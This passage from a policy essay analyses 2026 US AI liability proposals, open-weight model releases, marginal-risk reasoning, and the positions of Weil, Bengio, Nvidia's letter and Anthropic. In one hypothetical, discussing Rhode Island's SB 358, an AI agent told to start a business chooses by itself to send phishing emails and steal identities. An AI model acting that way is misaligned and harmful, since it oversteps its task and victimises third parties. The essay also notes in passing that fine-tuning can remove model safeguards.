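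California went further in 2026 for operating systems. Its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during setup and pass an age range on to apps. This is workable for Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free Linux system, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also appeared to make people who had only contributed code responsible for carrying it out. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open-source organisations warned that small projects might stop serving users in the state. Legislators responded with AB 1856, a bill under which anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it does not count as a provider. Colorado adopted a similar rule.

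Slater, who wrote a few weeks after Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights, argues that duties should follow an actor's real knowledge and control. He does not argue that openness should exempt anyone from regulation. He also points out that size thresholds don't remove the need for someone with technical and legal expertise to read each bill, find the clause that doesn't fit open development and persuade legislators to change it. Large companies employ people to do this, while volunteers have to hope that a foundation will do it for them. With bills pending in many states, some harmful clauses will get through.

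A licence test like California's for AI models would help with the third route, because it protects suppliers of any size. But Meta's Llama licence also let people copy, redistribute and modify the models, with restrictions, so a loosely worded test could exempt one of the world's richest companies because of the licence it chose. Exempting Linux did little harm because the state could still collect age signals from the companies whose operating systems most people use, whereas there may be no one else to hold responsible for a model that could help attack a power grid.

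A control test is more demanding if legislators apply it to the period before release. A releaser cannot control a copy on a stranger's computer, but it fully controls testing, data filtering and the decision to publish. A law could therefore excuse it from monitoring and recall but still hold it liable for carelessness before release. This would protect the university in the bank fraud example, where reasonable care would have required little, but not a large company that published a model without ever testing whether fine-tuning made it dangerous. As in negligence law, it would be difficult to define how much testing was enough.

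### Who supported what in 2026

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield large developers from liability for extreme harms. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. In the chilling-effect objection, relief from liability protects small developers, but this bill would protect large ones. In the power grid example, if the original developer had immunity, the grid's owner would look for someone else to sue, such as the startup that had fine-tuned the model or hosted it for the attacker. A university could not claim a shield meant for large developers. Small models rarely cause extreme harms, so this exclusion matters less than it may seem, but it is hard to see how the shield could make the market more open to newcomers. The best argument for the shield is the third route, since a company with immunity has less reason to keep its weights private.

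OpenAI had an obvious interest in the bill, and Anthropic may have had one too, even though it opposed the bill. Anthropic sells access to its models and does not publish their weights, so it would lose little from rules that are hard on open releases. In October it confirmed that it was circulating its own federal bill, which focuses on testing, reporting and outside evaluation. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and could seek that approval only if a disaster was imminent that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts reports that it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation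 and incident reporting, but does not list negligence law among them.

US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters reported the terms in September, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays that the government could also stop the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text, but the bill would override state AI laws and apply only to the most advanced models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models, and did not include Meta. If the final definition matches that list, the duty would fall mainly on companies that keep their best models closed,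 and most American open releases would be exempt because they are somewhat less advanced.

The summaries of some other proposals include no size test, and these proposals could matter more to small releasers. Senator Blackburn, who had complained to Google about Gemma, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act in March 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. In the bank fraud example, the university is a developer, and a court might well find fraud foreseeable.

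The AI LEAD Act's findings, in the text on congress.wiki, include that unpredictable liability harms industries, "particularly the small businesses of the United States". Supporters of the bill thus share the objectors' worry about small firms, and they propose one federal liability rule to address it. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the bill's grounds for suing developers, which include design defects, failure to warn and unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment. Limiting the last ground to defects present at deployment would help a releaser whose model became dangerous only after a stranger changed it. But the bill would apply to every suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct, so it could cover models that people published years ago and cannot recall. Liability for those past releases could not make anyone take more care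 with them, but it might frighten releasers by showing them that Congress was willing to change the rules after publication.

The summer's hacking incidents led to two further proposals in October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not add reasonable safeguards. Hawley aimed it at "Big Tech", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, but a test based on what developers know can also apply to small ones. A hobbyist who publishes an agent for testing website security knows that it can hack. A hobbyist with few assets would worry much more about prison than about damages. Someone who releases only model weights could argue that a model is not an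 agent until it is connected to tools, and a court would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

The other proposal is the draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7 that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, described it the same day as a way for injured people to obtain damages. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley–Murphy bill as a measure on hacking incidents. If it covers only such incidents, the victims of the bank fraud would gain nothing from it, but the company that owns the power grid might gain a lot, because it could sue without having been the developer's customer.

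Trahan's other bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats small developers more gently. She introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, following a discussion draft in June. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), that draft applied its audits, incident reports and civil penalties to large frontier developers. Trahan therefore favors a size threshold for audits and reporting, and a right to sue for damage that agents cause. This combination is defensible because an audit is a fixed cost that a startup may be unable to bear, whereas damages are due only when someone has suffered harm, and the developer's size does not reduce the victim's losses.

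### What Congress might pass

None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Crowell & Moring expect them to press for safety rules for frontier models but call the outcome uncertain under divided government, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Scott Wiener also won a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring attribute to him an agenda of independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, which is much like SB 1047 without its damages.

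*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the business group Leadership Now Project published a roadmap calling for AI liability rules. It also reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the act, which would leave stricter states free to set lower thresholds, or none. A model on a public website is available in every state, so the university group would have to check whether it was exempt in each one. A small releaser without a lawyer might find that harder than complying with any one law.

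## The reply that deterring dangerous releases is the purpose

The large companies that stay above any size threshold are also the ones most able to publish a dangerous model. Supporters of liability argue that if the prospect of damages stops such a company from publishing a model that would do more harm than good, the law has worked as a deterrent. They count only the loss of useful releases as chilling, so the dispute is over which releases the law would stop.

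This reply rests on the claim that some models would cause more expected harm than benefit if anyone could download them. Publication is permanent and users can remove the safeguards, so the developer can't correct a mistake after release. The developer also knows more about the model beforehand than any legislator or victim does. Liability for harm to strangers should lead it to withhold some models, mostly the harmful ones.

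The evidence is strongest on permanence. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed.

The developer holds the training data and can test the model before anyone else sees it, but its tests may not establish whether the model is dangerous. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators the same month that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The reply requires only that the developer be better informed than anyone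 else who could decide, not that it be certain. But the less the developer can learn from its tests, the more harmless models it will hold back along with the harmful ones.

### Bengio's defence of SB 1047

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made this reply during the fight over SB 1047. His August 2024 article, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), answered Fei-Fei Li's attack on the bill and appeared in the same magazine. According to a note at the end, Senator Wiener's office helped arrange the article.

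Bengio wrote that he had always supported open source but did not think it good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but the model was already out and "we can never go back". He argued that developers of much more capable open models would have to do more than ban "illegal activity" in their terms of service to comply with the bill. He also wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, rather than whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident".

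His example supports the claim about permanence better than it supports the bill, because the pornography fell far outside the catastrophes that SB 1047 covered. Casper and colleagues confirm that the problem was real, reporting that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. A legislator who wanted to prevent such images would need a different law with a much lower threshold of harm, and that law could apply to small releasers too.

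Bengio also thought that the $100 million threshold ensured the bill would not hamper startups. The threshold did spare startups the bill's legal duties, but those that build on Llama could still have lost their supply of models. He called the bill's requirements light but expected them to be demanding for very advanced open models. Both could be true, because the requirements would have been easy to meet for a developer whose model contained no useful information about weapons. But he never estimated for how many open models they would have been hard to meet.

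### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, relies on the courts more than Bengio does. His article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His summary of it, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes three changes to American law. Developers would be strictly liable for some AI harms. Courts could award punitive damages, which are added on top of compensation, without proof of malice or recklessness. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

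In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) prefers strict liability because he expects courts to apply negligence narrowly. He gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He thinks a court would likewise ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have kept the model private. If he is right, negligence law will let a careful company publish a model that nobody should publish, which SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have prevented.

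Weil calls fears that liability will chill innovation "overstated". He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it does. He compares this to making a power company pay for its pollution. The comparison works for a company that sells access to its models but not for the university group, which has no customers to charge. His article does not discuss open weights.

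Weil also argues that liability works when experts disagree about the danger, because legislators don't have to settle the science first. A developer that thinks the risk is small expects to pay little and publishes, while one that thinks the risk is large holds back. But the developers who most underestimate the danger, the ones Bengio worried about, are also the least deterred. Weil's insurance requirement is partly meant to address this, since an overconfident company would have to persuade an insurer that the risk is small.

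Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, covers much less misuse than his theory might suggest. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides by itself to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a human who did the same would be, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct. The university would not be liable for the fraud committed with its model, because the fraudster who fine-tuned it intended the fraud. A developer that releases a model openly could still be liable if the model misbehaves on its own when someone else runs it.

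### Two releases and their marginal risk

Whether the reply applies to a particular model depends mostly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, asks how much of that harm happens without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states what remains uncertain. Existing defences matter a great deal for phishing, because email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

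Suppose people can already download several models that would help with a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage, and the chance that someone succeeds with one of them is 0.4% a year. The expected harm is $40 million a year. A company then publishes another model that is no better. A quarter of would-be attackers switch to it, and nobody becomes an attacker because of it. The release adds no expected harm, but attacks that use the company's model now account for $10 million of the $40 million.

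A rule that held the company liable for everything attackers did with its model would therefore cost it $10 million a year for a release that added no harm. If the company gained only $3 million a year from publishing, it would withhold the model. Ordinary tort law might protect it, since a victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. But the company might not want to rely on a jury accepting that this attacker would have done equally well with another model. Supporters of the reply have no reason to want this release stopped, so they should want the marginal-risk test in the statute.

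Now suppose that a model is the first downloadable one that would let a person without laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. Publishing it would raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by half a percentage point, adding $5 billion of expected harm a year. The company could instead sell access on its own servers, refuse dangerous biology requests and consider publishing later. Publication would be justified only if an open model were worth over $5 billion a year more to the public than a monitored one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because people get around their safeguards too. Even so, the reply was made for this kind of case, and few opponents of liability defend such a release directly.

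Few real models fit either case neatly. OpenAI's gpt-oss might have added a lot of biological risk compared with a web search, but almost none compared with rival open models. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

A marginal-risk rule also puts nearly all the liability on whoever publishes first. Once the virus model is public, the next company to release an equally capable one adds little harm and owes little in damages. Every developer then has a reason to wait for someone else to release first. This waiting is good unless a developer beyond the law's reach is willing to go first.

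### Harmless models near the line

Developers cannot always tell whether a model is dangerous, so a rule that stops the release of the virus model will also stop some harmless models that resemble it. Suppose each harmless model is worth $500 million more to society as an open release than as a hosted service, and each dangerous one would cause $5 billion of expected harm. If the rule stops ten models and two are dangerous, it prevents $10 billion of harm at a cost of $4 billion. If it stops twenty and one is dangerous, it prevents $5 billion of harm at a cost of $9.5 billion. The rule breaks even when one in eleven of the stopped models is dangerous. Nobody knows the real proportion. It probably depends on where legislators set the threshold for liability, because a low threshold covers far more harmless models than dangerous ones.

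Ramakrishnan gives examples of releases that strict liability for all misuse would wrongly punish. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into a digital wallet, or make email so efficient that a criminal can send more malware. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay simply for publishing such a model. Courts already limit even negligence claims over ordinary sales. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences.

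A developer with a borderline model may be able to filter dangerous biology out of the training data instead of withholding the model. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on closely connected skills. Liability is therefore more likely to stop the release of a model that is very good at finding software flaws than of one whose main danger is biological.

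A more general problem for the reply is that liability does not account for the benefits of openness to other people. In the $50 million example, strict liability stopped a useful release because most of the benefit went to other people, and Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worst for general-purpose technologies. An English court said in 1880 that a dangerous machine whose profits could not cover the damage it did "ought to be suppressed". That test suits a machine whose owner collects most of its value, but it would leave out almost all of the benefit that a free model gives other people.

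Some economists would answer that the government should subsidise activities that greatly benefit others and leave strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He adds that a subsidised developer would still have a reason to make its model refuse useful requests that a few people might abuse. His objections are persuasive for most models, but they matter less for the virus model, because to justify open release its benefits would have to be worth billions more than if it were hosted.

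### Foreign substitutes

Chinese developers continue to publish strong open models, and American courts have little power over most of them. If an equal foreign model is already available, stopping an American release prevents almost no harm. This is the first of the two cases above, and a good marginal-risk test would allow the release anyway.

If the American model is clearly ahead, withholding it gains time. A six-month delay would avoid about $2.5 billion of the expected harm from the virus model, though a foreign developer might then publish something similar. Any further benefit depends on what defenders do with the time. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects defences against new pandemic viruses to take several years even in the best case, so a short delay would not give defenders enough time to develop them.

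If foreign developers are close behind and willing to publish, foreign competition weakens the reply most for the most dangerous models. But that is a reason not to rely on American liability alone. It doesn't show that an American company should publish such a model first, which could kill many people.

### Harm larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, which matters a great deal for the virus model. Suppose the company has $50 billion, and publishing would earn it $300 million a year. Its expected damages are at most 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million a year. It therefore publishes, even though the expected harm to everyone is twenty times that amount.

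Weil proposes punitive damages to solve this. If a smaller, related accident happens first, a court would charge the company for the larger disasters that the same behaviour risked. In the example, the part of the pandemic's cost that the company could never pay amounts to $4.75 billion a year in expected harm. If the company has an even chance each year of losing a suit over a smaller related accident, the punitive award would have to be $9.5 billion, which it could pay. If the chance is 10%, the award would have to be $47.5 billion, nearly everything the company owns.

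So punitive damages work only when smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil conceded in reply to a reader that his framework "wouldn't work very well" where developers expect few warning incidents. He also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, and wants courts to limit the extra damages to cases where the same precautions would reduce both. Courts would find that hard to judge, since they have never based punitive damages on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation.

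Compulsory insurance would take effect before any accident. No insurer could cover a $1 trillion pandemic, but one that had to cover even $20 billion of it would want at least $100 million a year for the virus model and would ask to see the test results. The insurer's review of those results may matter more than the premium. But insurers might all refuse to sell a policy, as Connaught found with its whooping cough vaccine in 1984, and an insurance requirement would then become a ban. If the requirement rose with capability, the university group would need little or no insurance, but the first company to publish an unusually capable model might be unable to buy any.

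### Testing before release

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot govern frontier AI by itself. He calls it "in certain respects perverse" because it can discourage developers from investigating risks, and he wants the government or neutral outside experts to ensure that developers look for risks and reduce them. In 2024 he and two colleagues described tort law as a gap-filler until such regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

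Weil's 2025 article gives two main reasons to distrust approval systems. First, regulators have to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree about both. Second, a company has little reason to keep improving safety once it has approval, whereas liability gives it a continuing reason. The second reason is strong for a chatbot that a company runs and updates, but weak for open weights, because nearly all the useful care a releaser can take comes before publication, when a test would take place.

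A testing agency can only look for dangers that someone has thought of, and Krueger's point about existing tests applies to official ones too. Liability covers whatever harm happens, including kinds nobody anticipated. It also costs the public little when releases are harmless, while a testing agency needs staff and equipment either way.

Hyperdimensional argues against liability by pointing out that innovative technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. The vaccines and launches needed official permission first, so the law had replaced some of the pressure of lawsuits with advance control. They are therefore better precedents for replacing liability with testing than for having neither.

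Liability and testing before release seem to suit different harms from open models. Damages make most sense where a company could pay them and a victim could trace the harm to its model. For a danger like the virus, where the company could not pay and the release could not be reversed, testing before release works better, with liability covering whatever the tests miss. SB 1047 used both, though it relied on developers to test their own models.

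### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's position

The argument returned in July 2026, when officials in Washington were debating how to respond to powerful Chinese open models. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes it as an effort to prevent government restrictions.

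The letter concedes the reply's claim about permanence. It acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the original developer loses control of the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that more people can find and fix problems when they can examine a model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to widen access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

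The letter never mentions liability. It supports protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and damages come closer to that description than a ban or a test before release, because a victim can collect them only after being hurt. Its signatories would not necessarily welcome a bill based on that reading, since the first 25 included Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047.

OpenAI was not among them. 杨 reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed Nvidia's support for open models and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI. OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes both and had passed 270 names by August 3. The non-profit EleutherAI signed too, but many others, such as Spotify, Uber and Zoom, are better known for using models than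 for publishing them, and have the same interest as the startups that depend on Llama.

Signing did not commit anyone to publishing anything. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune* that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, which left it alone in defending the closed business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

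Amodei set out Anthropic's position within days. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei opposes a reported proposal to stop American companies from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to launch cyber or biological attacks. He is more worried that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a danger he thinks is the same whether or not they publish the weights. He supports tighter controls on chips and on large-scale distillation.

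For misuse, he proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. He also cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules as a possible way to make open weights safer.

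A test that treats open and closed models alike could still be harder on open ones, because a company whose model fails can add monitoring if it hosts the model but may have no acceptable safeguard if it publishes the weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a rule, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention liability.

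The two documents agree on more than the public dispute suggested. Both accept that open weights spread useful technology and strengthen competition, though Amodei makes the claim about competition only for some uses. Both oppose a blanket ban and recognise that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Both also support targeted legal measures against improper distillation.

The letter says that wide access to a powerful model helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that only rigorous testing before release can answer the question. The answer may differ between fields. A company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers exploit them, although Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Amodei's strongest example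 is biology, where he fears that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, long before anyone could make and distribute a vaccine.
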